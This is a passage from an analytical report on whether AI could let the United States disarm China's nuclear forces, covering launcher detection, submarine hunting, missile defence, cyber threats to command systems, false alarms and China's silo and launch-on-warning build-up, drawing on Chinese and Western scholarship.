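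The Israeli case also shows how far such an operation can fall short, since Iran still fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel during the twelve-day war. Israel could accept that because the warheads were conventional, but an attacker who left China with a tenth as many nuclear missiles would have failed catastrophically. Neither operation tested drones against hardened silos. Prawdzik (2023), in *Wargame Report*, recounts exercises that the Center for a New American Security ran in 2022, in which a larger and more varied arsenal made China's second strike more survivable. That result conflicts with CSIS's view on numbers, but war games record how players behave and can't establish whether a particular sensor would find a launcher, so neither piece of evidence settles the matter.

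Drones also worry Chinese authors for a political reason. A president who would never order a nuclear first strike might order or threaten a conventional attack on the same launchers. Zhang Yan's 2018 article, discussed in the previous section, credited precision guidance and information networks with giving conventional weapons this role, and AI extends his argument. Cai thinks leaders are more likely to threaten a conventional attack than a nuclear one. Such a threat might make China back down in a crisis. Alternatively, China might fire its nuclear weapons before it lost them, use the surviving ones after a partly successful attack, or use one by accident in the confusion.

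In each case China would be using nuclear weapons first, while Washington might believe it was still fighting a conventional war and might not even know it was attacking nuclear weapons. Zhao (2011), in *Conventional Counterforce Strike*, argued that a conventional strike of this kind is more likely to aim at tactical nuclear forces than at intercontinental missiles. China's DF-26, a shorter-range mobile missile, can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American commanders would want to destroy conventional DF-26s early in a war because these missiles threaten ships and bases. Even an AI system that recognised the launcher perfectly could not determine which warhead was on it. Better detection could make inadvertent escalation more likely even if the United States had no plan to disarm China.

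### Hunting the submarines

China's missile submarines are noisy, which already gives the United States an advantage at sea, and AI would add to it. In *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, Wu (2011) judged the Type 094 vulnerable even in shallow waters, where echoes and surface traffic usually help a submarine hide. In 2023 China reportedly launched an attack submarine with a pump-jet, which is quieter than a propeller.

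During the Cold War, the United States laid arrays of microphones on the seabed to pick up the steady tones of submarine machinery. These arrays could detect noisy Soviet boats across an entire ocean. Their range shrank dramatically as the boats became quieter, so the US Navy added upward-looking sensors at narrow passages. Each of these sensors covers little water but can detect even a very quiet submarine passing overhead. The method is effective against China because Chinese submarines can reach the open Pacific only through gaps in a chain of islands that the United States and its allies control.

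Another method is for an attack submarine to wait outside an enemy's port and follow a missile submarine when it leaves. The attack submarine must be the quieter of the two and stay close enough to hear the other without being heard. Following a quiet submarine this closely risks a collision and occupies an expensive vessel for weeks.

Chinese analysts fear that unmanned vessels could take over the job. Li and Wu describe the Sea Hunter, an American surface vessel that can operate for three months without human intervention, and a large underwater drone meant to work for 70 days or more. The analysts whom China Brief cites expect AI to let cheaper underwater drones detect a missile submarine at a narrow passage, then follow it or drive it out of an area. One expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing stresses that China is especially exposed because it has fewer missile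 submarines than other nuclear powers and they perform worse. (China could use the same method against American boats, and some of the analysts appear to have that in mind.)

The sceptics reply that nobody could build enough drones to cover the sea. Their claim can be roughly checked by assuming that each drone could hear a submarine up to five kilometres away in every direction, and so cover about 79 square kilometres. The South China Sea, which is about 3.5 million square kilometres, would need about 45,000 drones on station, plus more to replace those returning for power or repair. The Bohai Sea would need about 1,000, and a line of drones across the 250-kilometre Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, would need only 25.

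So the sceptics have a strong case about searching the open ocean but a weak one about watching the straits that lead to it. This distinction matters less for China than it seems, because its submarines would probably stay in home waters during a war. They would not have to pass the drones in the Luzon Strait, but they would have far less water to hide in than the sceptics' case assumes. In the Bohai Sea, the main obstacle to a thousand American drones would be the Chinese navy. A drone that did find a submarine would also have trouble reporting it, since radio barely travels through seawater and surfacing could reveal the drone.

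In peacetime, the attacker may need none of this, because all the boats can be in harbour at once.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defence is the last step in the Chinese argument, and the one Li and Wu examine in the most detail. Early-warning sensors detect a launch, a radar tracks the incoming objects to help identify the warhead, and a ground-based interceptor flies into space to collide with it. The United States says it built the system to defend against countries such as North Korea. But missiles from China would pass through much the same region, and the interceptors in Alaska and California could engage them too.

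Some American scientists proposed a different design, which would hit missiles soon after launch, while their engines were still burning. This might work against a small country, where interceptors could be based close to the launch site, but not against one as large as China. Li and Wu consider Washington's rejection of the idea significant because the United States could have chosen a design that was physically incapable of threatening China's deterrent, but instead offered verbal assurances about the one it built.

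Li and Wu count 44 to 64 interceptors and assume that the defence would fire four at each warhead. That is enough to engage 11 to 16 warheads, which is trivial against China's whole force but significant against what was left after a US strike. Pimpale's 2026 analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, uses the lower count and assumes that each interceptor has a 55% chance of success. If failures were independent, four shots would stop a warhead about 96% of the time, but there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of 11 warheads got through.

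That estimate assumes the defence can distinguish warheads from decoys. A missile can release light balloons along with its warhead, and in the vacuum of space they follow the same path as the much heavier warhead. With three convincing balloons for every warhead, 44 interceptors could cover fewer than three real warheads.

Li and Wu explain how new radars could help the United States tell Chinese warheads from cheap decoys. A radar near the target sees mainly the front of an approaching warhead, so a decoy needs to look right only from the front. The American THAAD radar in South Korea would see Chinese missiles from behind as they flew towards the United States, and could detect differences between the backs of the warheads and the decoys. China could make the backs match, at some cost. Another American weakness is that a radar measures distance well and sideways position poorly, while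 an interceptor's heat sensor does the opposite. If both look from the same direction, the radar may identify the warhead, but there may be no good way to match it to an object the interceptor detects. A planned radar in Hawaii would have looked from the side and eased this problem, but the programme had stalled by 2024.

Telling warheads from decoys is a pattern-recognition problem, so it is a natural use for AI. Ding and Jiang report that the US Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to detection, tracking and discrimination. Their most concrete example is Pathfinder, a program that analyses data from radars guarding the northern approaches to North America. Pathfinder has shown that it can track small drones, but that is far from picking out a warhead in a cloud of balloons moving at several kilometres a second. The Pentagon also has very little real data on Chinese decoys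 with which to train a model.

Li and Wu point out that submarine hunting and missile defence reinforce each other. If the US Navy can follow a missile submarine, it can sink the submarine before it fires. If the Navy knows only roughly where the submarine is, it can send ships with interceptors to wait nearby. Better detection can therefore help the attacker even if it is imperfect, as long as missile defence can make up for the shortfall.

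### Testing the fear against models of a first strike

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2020) modelled how much of China's nuclear force would have survived a Soviet strike in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. Because China relied on it anyway, he concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he calls the principle "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the enemy must always have enough doubt about destroying China's whole force to be deterred from attacking.

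By that standard, AI that merely increased the expected number of Chinese missiles destroyed would not be enough, because China has lived with poor odds of retaliating before. In an earlier presentation of the model, Wu (2019) thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical resources. If he is right, even a very successful American programme would only return China to that level, though its leaders might not accept this calmly. Wu made the forecast before the silo fields appeared, which strengthen it, and before the recent progress in AI, which weakens it.

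Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, have long stressed the attacker's advantages. Their 2006 work described how the United States might carry out a disarming strike, although Pimpale considers several of its assumptions optimistic. Their *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argued that accurate weapons were defeating hardened shelters and that better sensors were defeating concealment. These trends began long before modern AI. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) discussed American capabilities that might eliminate China's ability to retaliate, and the pressure these would put on China to build more weapons or change its strategy. Together with Wu's results, this work makes Chinese anxiety look reasonable, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike would succeed.

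Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani studied the effect of AI more directly in a *Foreign Affairs* article on the end of mutual assured destruction, and discussed it in November 2025 on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani used to direct technology and national security policy at the White House. Their answer, as summarised in the title of the published interview, is that AI "probably" won't end nuclear deterrence. They take the possibility seriously because a country that could escape retaliation would gain enormous power to coerce others. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed them, they also think AI could make the world more dangerous even if deterrence holds, through arms races, riskier postures and shorter response times.

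Much of the equipment for a disarming strike on China does not exist, or exists only in small numbers.

| Task | Built or in service | Prototype, plan or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Finding launchers | Imaging satellites, airborne moving-target radar, software for sorting drone video | Satellite radar that follows moving launchers continuously (a prototype was due about a year after April 2024, according to Li and Wu) |
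| Attacking launchers | Nuclear missiles, conventional precision weapons | Drone swarms that can reach dispersed launchers deep inside China |
| Hunting submarines | Seabed and towed microphones, attack submarines, the Sea Hunter | Undersea drones in the numbers needed to search Chinese home waters |
| Intercepting missiles | 44 or more ground-based interceptors | Thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, in Pimpale's scenario |

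Pimpale argues that AI could fill in the right-hand column. Most of the Chinese texts discuss software for particular military tasks, while he imagines AI systems in the mid-2030s that do most programming and office work and much of the engineering. These systems would speed up weapons research and make satellites and interceptors far cheaper. A shorter version, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), argues that a large lead in AI could upset the balance that has restrained the great powers since the 1950s.

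Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime, when nearly all of China's weapons are in known places. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, and he thinks China's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. A huge missile defence would then intercept missiles launched by any weapons that survived. Surveillance becomes critical only if China has already dispersed its launchers. He thinks AI could still find most of them, though he concedes that China could dig tunnels and build decoys fairly quickly.

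The scenario is useful because it shows how much would have to go right. Pimpale calls his analysis qualitative because much of the necessary data is secret. He accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. The United States would also have to launch 100,000 interceptors without alarming China, perhaps by disguising them as something like orbital data centres. He estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a usable capability, and puts the current American lead at about seven months. Unless that lead grew a great deal, China would have similar AI long before the United States had finished, and could use it to design better decoys, tunnels and missiles.

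China could see a slow build-up of satellites and interceptors, but it could have more trouble with a sudden, secret advance in software. Launchers of one type share a shape, a convoy pattern, a radio system and a set of driving habits. If American analysts trained a model to recognise that combination, the Pentagon could install it on satellites already in orbit and might find nearly all the launchers on the same day. The missiles would then be vulnerable at the same time, for the reason given in the first section, and adding more launchers of the same type would help much less than one would expect from a simple count. Mixing launchers with silos and submarines protects against this better, because a method that finds one will not necessarily find the others.

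The attacker's mistakes would also be linked, because a decoy or paint scheme that fooled the model once would probably fool it across the whole country. A test result of 99% might therefore mean that the United States would destroy 99 launchers out of 100, or that it would destroy nearly all of them until China changed its camouflage, and very few after that. American engineers could test their software on pictures of Chinese exercises, but not on a wartime dispersal that China had never shown them. China has a similar problem, because its engineers can test their camouflage only against Chinese satellites and AI.

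## Could AI disable or rush China's decision to retaliate?

Before any surviving launcher can fire, someone has to recognise that an attack has happened and identify the attacker. A leader with the authority to retaliate has to be alive and in contact with the forces, and the crew has to receive an order they can authenticate. If an enemy prevents any of this, hundreds of missiles could sit unused in their tunnels. Even a day's delay would give the attacker time to search for the surviving launchers.

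Some Chinese authors fear that AI could help the United States paralyse China's command system. Others fear that the system would keep running on bad information, or that leaders would have so little time that they launched by mistake. A government that expects paralysis to cut it off from its forces can prepare to launch quickly, or let officers outside the capital fire on their own authority, but either measure tends to make a mistaken launch more likely.

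### How an order would reach the missiles

The Chinese government describes the aims of its nuclear command system but says almost nothing about how it works, so most public information comes from outside researchers. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, relies largely on a 2024 report by Wood, Stone and Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute. They think the Central Military Commission would most likely send a nuclear order straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint headquarters that would run a conventional campaign. Command decisions come from a Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing. The regional theatre commands and the services also have command posts, some deep underground and others on vehicles or aircraft.

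Because the chain of command is so short, few people could act if Beijing stopped communicating. Nobody outside China knows what a brigade commander is supposed to do after losing contact with the Commission, or whether anyone has the authority to replace its members if they die.

Warning information seems to travel by a different route. China is thought to be building a layered network of early-warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and radars designed to detect stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. According to Wood and colleagues, joint theatre command posts would collect and analyse the data. The same theatre commands would run a conventional war over Taiwan, so American forces would have ordinary military reasons to jam, hack or bomb them, and could accidentally disable part of China's nuclear warning system.

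Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that losing a conventional war quickly would not necessarily undermine deterrence, because nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat. He sees command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces as an exception, since they could put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional war.

Spare communication links protect the system only if they fail for different reasons. A flaw in shared software can disable every link that uses it, whereas a bomb usually destroys only one. Suppose the Commission has three independent ways to reach a brigade, each with a 20% chance of failing in an attack. The chance that all three fail is 0.8%. If all three run the same software, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker has found a way to shut that software down, the chance of losing all three rises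 to about 5.8%. Adding a fourth link with the same software would reduce the chance of losing every link only to about 5.2%.

### Could a cyberattack paralyse the command system?

In October 2021, according to China Brief's summary, analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argued in the journal *Information Security and Communications Privacy* that AI-assisted cyberattacks could "paralyse" (瘫痪) nuclear weapons systems so fast that the victim would struggle to detect the attack, issue a warning and establish who was responsible. They thought this would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, especially for a country that launches on warning. The Pentagon thinks China is preparing to be able to do so.

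In this argument, the danger comes more from the lack of time to decide than from damage. If a command post loses contact with its radars, the staff may not know whether the cause is an equipment fault, an intrusion by a third country, or the start of an American nuclear strike. A government that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating can wait to find out, but one that plans to launch before the warheads land may have only minutes, and it could treat a cyberattack that destroyed nothing as a reason to fire.

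Other Chinese writers worry that cheaper and more capable tools might let terrorists or third countries set nuclear powers against each other through "smart intrusions" (智能入侵). Chinese experts also see a precedent in the Bush and Obama administrations' attempts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme with cyberattacks. Those attempts show that Washington is willing to attack a nuclear programme this way, but they are poor evidence that such attacks would work against China, which has far more resources and redundant systems.

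AI has become much better at breaking into computer networks since 2021, and by 2026 the leading systems could do much of this work with little human help. This makes the fear in the Chinese papers more plausible than it was when they were written. But much of the evidence comes from simulated networks, which poorly represent isolated military networks. In these tests, the attacker starts with some way to reach the target. A nuclear command network may have no internet connection, use equipment that no outsider has a copy of, and have operators who can fall back on a telephone line or a courier. Isolated systems can still be sabotaged, as Iran's uranium centrifuges were in 2010, but that operation required detailed knowledge of the plant.

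Preventing nuclear retaliation through a cyberattack is also harder than ordinary cybercrime. A thief needs only one way into a bank, but the attacker here has to block every channel to nearly every surviving launcher, at the right moment and for long enough. The attacker can't rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and a routine software update could remove its access shortly before a war. An American president would risk losing several cities by relying on a program that had never run against its target.

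Winter-Levy and Lalwani are similarly cautious. They accept that AI might prevent retaliation by disabling command networks, but doubt that it would be easy, partly because rivals will protect their systems, as they have throughout the nuclear age. A 2021 article in the Chinese periodical *Journal of Intelligence* recommended adding redundancy, tailoring defences to each piece of infrastructure, and making the network's structure less predictable and harder to map. Chinese analysts also expect AI to help defenders find their own weaknesses. Some foresee a continuing race in which each country looks for flaws in the other's nuclear systems while repairing its own.

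Even a failed intrusion could be dangerous. If Chinese technicians found American software inside a nuclear communications system, they might be unable to tell whether it was there to spy or to shut the system down. They could take months to investigate in peacetime, but during a war over Taiwan their superiors might assume it was there to shut the system down. If AI made intrusions easier, such discoveries would become more common.

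### False data and false alarms

Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, a foreign ministry think tank, argued in April 2025 that building AI into NC3 would raise the risk of nuclear escalation in several ways. His article appeared in *The Paper*, a Shanghai news outlet, and China Brief's introduction to it mentions miscalculation, vulnerable systems and unintended escalation. None of these requires giving a machine the authority to launch. AI could process early-warning data or suggest responses while a person still made the final decision, and an error at either stage could mislead that person.

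Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, made much the same point to the New York Times, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. He said that nobody is giving launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. Chinese and American leaders have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not address AI's influence on the information behind the decision.

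Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic. Hypothetically, a radar station could mistake a satellite launch for a missile, and software at the theatre command could include the mistake in a summary. If another program in Beijing then counted the station's report and the summary as separate evidence, the leadership would think two sources had detected a missile when there was only one.

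An enemy could also plant the errors. A July 2021 article in the PLA Daily described how an opponent who knew what information an AI model relied on could mislead it by revealing or hiding things. For example, the United States might fly its bombers and tankers in the same pattern before every exercise until Chinese software learned to treat the pattern as harmless. Other Chinese experts worry about deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings of people saying things they never said. An enemy could leak a fake recording of a senior leader to another country's intelligence service. This could convince a government that an attack was coming, although it would not launch a missile by itself, since crews need an authenticated order.

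False data does more harm when people don't question it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement or other evidence. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that some Chinese researchers think commanders might trust automated assessments too much in a crisis. Experimental evidence supports this concern. Horowitz describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to do a monitoring task either alone or with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft partly because they trusted the system's identification of targets too much.

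In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz fears that a future Petrov might defer to a more impressive machine, or that a government might eliminate the post. AI designed to detect nuclear attacks would also have to learn largely from simulations, because there are no recordings of a real attack. China Brief cites a Chinese observer who likewise thinks a shortage of good data could make AI unreliable in nuclear systems.

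The American military tries to guard against false alarms through "dual phenomenology", a requirement that two different kinds of sensor confirm an incoming attack. These are usually satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track the missiles in flight. The following hypothetical example shows why independent confirmation helps. In it, the sensors always detect a real attack, and a single system produces a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

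| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one system | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Peacetime, two independent systems | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99.9% |
| Severe crisis, one system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

With one system, ten of every eleven peacetime alarms would be false. In a severe crisis, the same alarm would almost certainly be real, but only if leaders were right to put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. If they had greatly exaggerated American hostility and the chance was still 1 in 100,000, they would feel 99% sure of an attack that was only 9% likely. Inflated beliefs about American intentions or capabilities can therefore make a false alarm more dangerous even when the equipment works properly.

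China now has both kinds of sensor, but it may not keep their evidence separate. Richter and Tom report in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that Chinese researchers have worked on merging the readings into a single assessment, often with machine learning. Researchers linked to the PLA's missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, have tried to make detection faster and more automatic by merging data this way. Merging can help because a good reading from one sensor can correct a bad one from another. But an officer who sees only "missile, 98% confidence" can't easily tell whether two sensors agreed or one sensor dominated the calculation. If a single flaw could fool the combined system, the first row of the table would apply instead of the second.

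Richter and Tom also cite signs that the PLA puts speed ahead of caution. A 2018 analysis of 904 technical Chinese-language writings on AI found that their authors, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing a real attack. More recently, a research director in the Rocket Force received praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. Chinese engineers study false alarms, but they mostly propose better ways to filter signals, and Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural checks.

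This is suggestive evidence at best. Engineers naturally write about engineering solutions, and China is unlikely to publish the checks its officers must complete before a launch. Richter and Tom themselves say it is hard to assess with high confidence whether China requires two kinds of confirmation. They think China is unlikely to have a system that retaliates automatically. The PLA Daily has also printed a warning against building one, citing nuclear false alarms in 1980 and 1983.

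### The 90-second estimate

Two Academy of Military Sciences researchers estimated, hypothetically, that the United States could use AI and other technologies to shorten its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Some retellings don't make clear that the estimate was about American decisions. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, wrote of the time available for decisions in nuclear crises, and added that China's leaders would have to choose between launching on warning and risking their whole arsenal. The accounts in udn, Clubic and La Nouvelle Tribune do not attribute that choice to the researchers.

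Lautier, in *IA et nucléaire*, stresses that nothing in the reporting demonstrates a working American system of this kind. None of these press accounts explains how the researchers arrived at 90 seconds, so the number deserves little weight on its own. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials do want to use AI to speed up decisions and deliver orders quickly and securely. They insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons.

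Requiring a human decision also limits how much the process can be shortened. Software could detect a launch, sort the evidence, list options and send out the order very quickly, but the president would still need time to understand the situation. Someone reading 200 words a minute could read 300 words in 90 seconds, with no time left to ask a question. At that speed, the president might formally decide but would mostly be approving a recommendation, and automation bias would do the most harm in that situation.

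The starting figure of 15 to 30 minutes raises another difficulty. It is about how long a long-range missile takes to arrive, depending on where it comes from, so the researchers may have been thinking of an American president responding to an incoming attack. A president planning a first strike would not face that deadline. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have only minutes under launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. If China keeps its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, it has little reason to fear faster American retaliation, but it would have reason to fear a faster American launch made by mistake.

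Suppose China fired a conventional DF-26 missile at an American base, and American software classified it as a nuclear attack. With 20 minutes before an American response, Chinese officials might reach Washington by telephone, or American officers might notice that only one missile was in the air. Neither would be likely in 90 seconds. The danger would come from a bad American procedure, and China could do almost nothing about it except avoid firing missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

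Beijing also worries about its mobile launchers. Udn reports that Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the New York Times that China fears AI would let the United States strike as soon as any weapon left its hiding place or began to move. On the same assumptions as the earlier table of delays, if the attacker takes 15 minutes to decide and its missile flies for ten, the launcher has 25 minutes to move, and the attacker needs about 17 warheads to cover the area it could have reached. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the attacker needs about four.

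That is a large improvement, but the United States would not need a faster presidential decision to get it. A president who had already chosen to attack could authorise the strike beforehand and let the military update the targets. The important delay would then be the time it takes a new sighting to reach the weapon, which AI could shorten no matter how long the president took to decide.

### Could AI make a crisis safer?

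Some Chinese scholars think AI could help steady a crisis. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argued in 2018 that nuclear powers that distrust each other have trouble judging each other's intentions, and that more efficient reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information. Saalman also reports their view that technical measures could solve part of the problem, such as strengthening silos so that more survive a first strike. AI might also help inspectors monitor nuclear facilities during disarmament.

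The effect of better reconnaissance depends on whether it mainly reveals what the other side is preparing to do or where its weapons are hidden. If Chinese satellites showed that American bombers were still parked and their crews still on leave, Beijing could safely ignore a doubtful radar alarm. The same alarm would be harder to ignore if American satellites were tracking every Chinese launcher, even though both countries' satellites might use very similar software.

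Chen and Zhu saw this problem too. Elsewhere in the same report, they argued that AI could be dangerous just by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even without destroying the basis of deterrence. They suggested that a defender might attack the enemy's sensors or mislead them with deception and AI-generated data. The United States could easily take an attack on its satellites as preparation for war. Chen and Zhu acknowledged that such measures could lead to accidental escalation, and that countries might eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing.

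Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued more broadly in 2022 that AI could make reviews of nuclear arsenals more efficient and so strengthen arms control agreements. He thought it could also make early warning more reliable and improve the performance of NC3 and autonomous delivery systems. Saalman cites his article among Chinese works that warn about AI and nuclear weapons. So Chinese optimists and pessimists are often the same people, and they disagree mainly about how governments will use the technology.

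Chinese scientists have since tried to build an AI tool for verification. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes a system from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, based on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists proposed more than a decade earlier. The developers had to train it on sensitive data, including the specifications of real warheads, and to convince Chinese military leaders that it would not leak secrets. They would also have to persuade other countries, especially the United States, to give up older inspection methods. Even if the system works, it would help in peacetime, under an agreement that does not yet exist, and could not be used to judge whether an alarm was real.

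Chinese experts cited by China Brief think AI could improve early warning by screening incoming data and helping tell real warnings from false ones, which would give leaders more time to respond. Horowitz agrees that faster detection could "buy back time". In Pimpale's surprise attack scenario, the missiles arrive in about ten minutes and China's leaders need 15 to respond. If software cut those 15 minutes to five, the leaders would have about five minutes to spare. They could use that time to check the alarm, which would make a mistaken launch less likely. But they could also see a realistic chance of launching before impact for the first time, which might make a mistaken launch possible.

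The Nautilus Institute's older study, *Emerging Technologies in Future PLA Nuclear Command Control and Communications*, likewise concluded that new technology could give China more confidence in its command system, or create new risks of miscalculation because the technology was complex and untested.

Horowitz tries to explain when each outcome is more likely by describing three periods in the life of a technology. At first people expect too much of it, and automation bias is the main danger. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and may ignore a system that has correctly identified a false alarm. With enough experience, their trust matches what the technology can do. He presents this as a conceptual model, and says there isn't yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

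Early warning may be a hard case for this model. A doctor who uses AI to read X-rays can learn from thousands of patients when to trust it. A missile-warning crew can learn from test launches, satellite launches and false alarms, but not from a real nuclear attack. The crew could therefore become very confident that the software recognises ordinary launches without knowing how it would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it.

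Horowitz also gives reasons to expect restraint. Armed forces want their weapons to work, test them heavily, and dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates. China's leaders control warheads and launch orders tightly, which suggests they share that dislike. They seem unlikely to hand launch authority to a program.

Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a country is that it can retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. The United States, with its quiet submarines, can be patient. But if Chinese experts persuade their leaders that American AI threatens China's deterrent, those leaders may adopt faster, less reliable systems, even if the threat is exaggerated.

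China's leaders would be under less pressure to decide quickly if they were sure that enough missiles, and some means of ordering their use, would survive an attack. If an alarm was doubtful, they could then wait to see whether sensors detected nuclear explosions. Underground command posts, separate communication links and agreed successors to the top leaders would all help, and none of these measures requires AI.

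## What has China done to keep its force survivable, and is AI a reason?

China has dug silos and tunnels, deployed more road-mobile launchers, and given its submarines a longer-range missile. It has also built satellites and radars that could let it fire before an American attack lands. PLA authors were calling for some of this before Chinese experts wrote much about AI, so AI is unlikely to have caused the build-up as a whole, although it may be one reason the build-up continues.

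### Silos, launchers and submarines

Besides the 320 silos in its northern deserts, China is adding 30 in its central-eastern mountains for the older, liquid-fuelled DF-5 missile. Kristensen and colleagues point out that these 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based intercontinental missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American intercontinental missile force.

Silos are a sensible response to the fear that American sensors will find mobile launchers, because an attacker must still use warheads to destroy silos whose locations are public. The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 intercontinental launchers but only 400 missiles for them, so many silos may be empty. But silos are still vulnerable to accurate American warheads. China can only address this by building more silos or by launching the missiles before the warheads arrive.

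Satellite images show that crews have been tunnelling since early 2025 into a mountain between the two halves of the Yumen silo field, next to what is probably its headquarters. By March 2026 they had built two entrances. The Hami field already has two underground sites, one with three entrances and one with five, while nobody has found any at Yulin, where the land is flatter. Kristensen and colleagues think the tunnels could hold warheads, which need protection from desert heat, dust and floods. If they do, crews could arm the missiles without waiting for a convoy from a regional store. But the warheads would sit beside some of the most obvious targets in China, and an attacker could try to block the few entrances.

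China has kept adding mobile launchers. Its DF-31A brigades have gone from six launchers to 12 each, seven brigades now operate the DF-31AG, and about 28 launchers carry the larger DF-41. The Rocket Force also trains for what it calls "survival protection". Soldiers learn each other's jobs so that, for example, a driver can launch the missile if the launch crew is dead.

In one such exercise in November 2021, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to fire from where they stood. At the launcher speed and blast radius assumed earlier, the battalion could not have escaped a nuclear warhead in five minutes. The Chinese account did not specify whether the battalion's own missiles were nuclear or conventional.

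At sea, the most useful change is the JL-3 missile, which has a range of about 10,000 kilometres. A submarine with the older JL-2 had to sail deep into the Pacific to reach the continental United States, past straits where the United States would have sensors and drones. With the JL-3, it can fire from the Bohai Sea. Since May 2025, one submarine has appeared periodically at Jianggezhuang, a northern base that had not hosted a boat of its class for almost a decade. Kristensen and colleagues consider the purpose unclear, but the base would suit submarines that needed to fire from northern waters.

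On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Outside analysts believe it was a JL-2, flying to its maximum range for the first time, rather than the newer JL-3. That is slightly puzzling, because the Pentagon estimates that China has already replaced all its deployed JL-2s. China may have fired a missile it had withdrawn from service, or some submarines may still carry JL-2s. Either way, the test gave a crew practice at launching a missile, which it can't rehearse in port, but did not make the submarine quieter.

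Other programmes are meant to get surviving missiles past American defences. The DF-5B can carry up to five warheads. In July 2021 China tested a weapon that flew around the world before releasing a glider, covering about 40,000 kilometres in all. Such a weapon could approach from a direction that American radars do not watch closely.

### From alarm to launch

In an early warning counterstrike, China would detect the incoming American missiles, decide that the attack was real, and launch its silo-based missiles before the warheads could destroy them.

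The launch-on-warning sequence would begin with infrared satellites. China describes the satellites thought to fill this role as communications test satellites. *Launch on warning*, Defence24's summary of research on the subject, places them over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025), a study for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, counts three. The Pentagon thinks there were probably five by early 2025. With so few, losing one could open a large gap in coverage, and Chinese analysts argue that China needs more sensors to confirm an attack with confidence.

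Radars would detect an attack after satellites did. China has built at least seven large radars at six sites since 2009, with a reported range of about 4,000 kilometres. An intercontinental missile travels at roughly seven kilometres a second, so a radar with that range would detect it about ten minutes before it arrived. The flight from the United States takes about half an hour. A satellite could therefore raise the alarm with almost 30 minutes left, but waiting for a radar to confirm it would use up two-thirds of that time.

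China's leaders would then have to decide. The Central Military Commission issues the order, but *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top political body, must also agree to an alert or a launch. According to Defence24, assembling both groups in under half an hour would be practically impossible. They might already be together in a crisis, but in a surprise attack someone would have to act on instructions agreed beforehand. Defence24's greater concern is that a planned response would start automatically and nobody would stop it. Cheng doubts that Xi would delegate launch authority, because Xi has centralised power and repeatedly purged the Rocket Force's leaders.

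Finally, the order would have to reach the crews, who would authenticate it and fire. Solid-fuel missiles can launch within minutes because they don't need fueling first. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that, according to the Pentagon, China launched several intercontinental missiles "in quick succession" in December 2024, after a similar test in September 2023.

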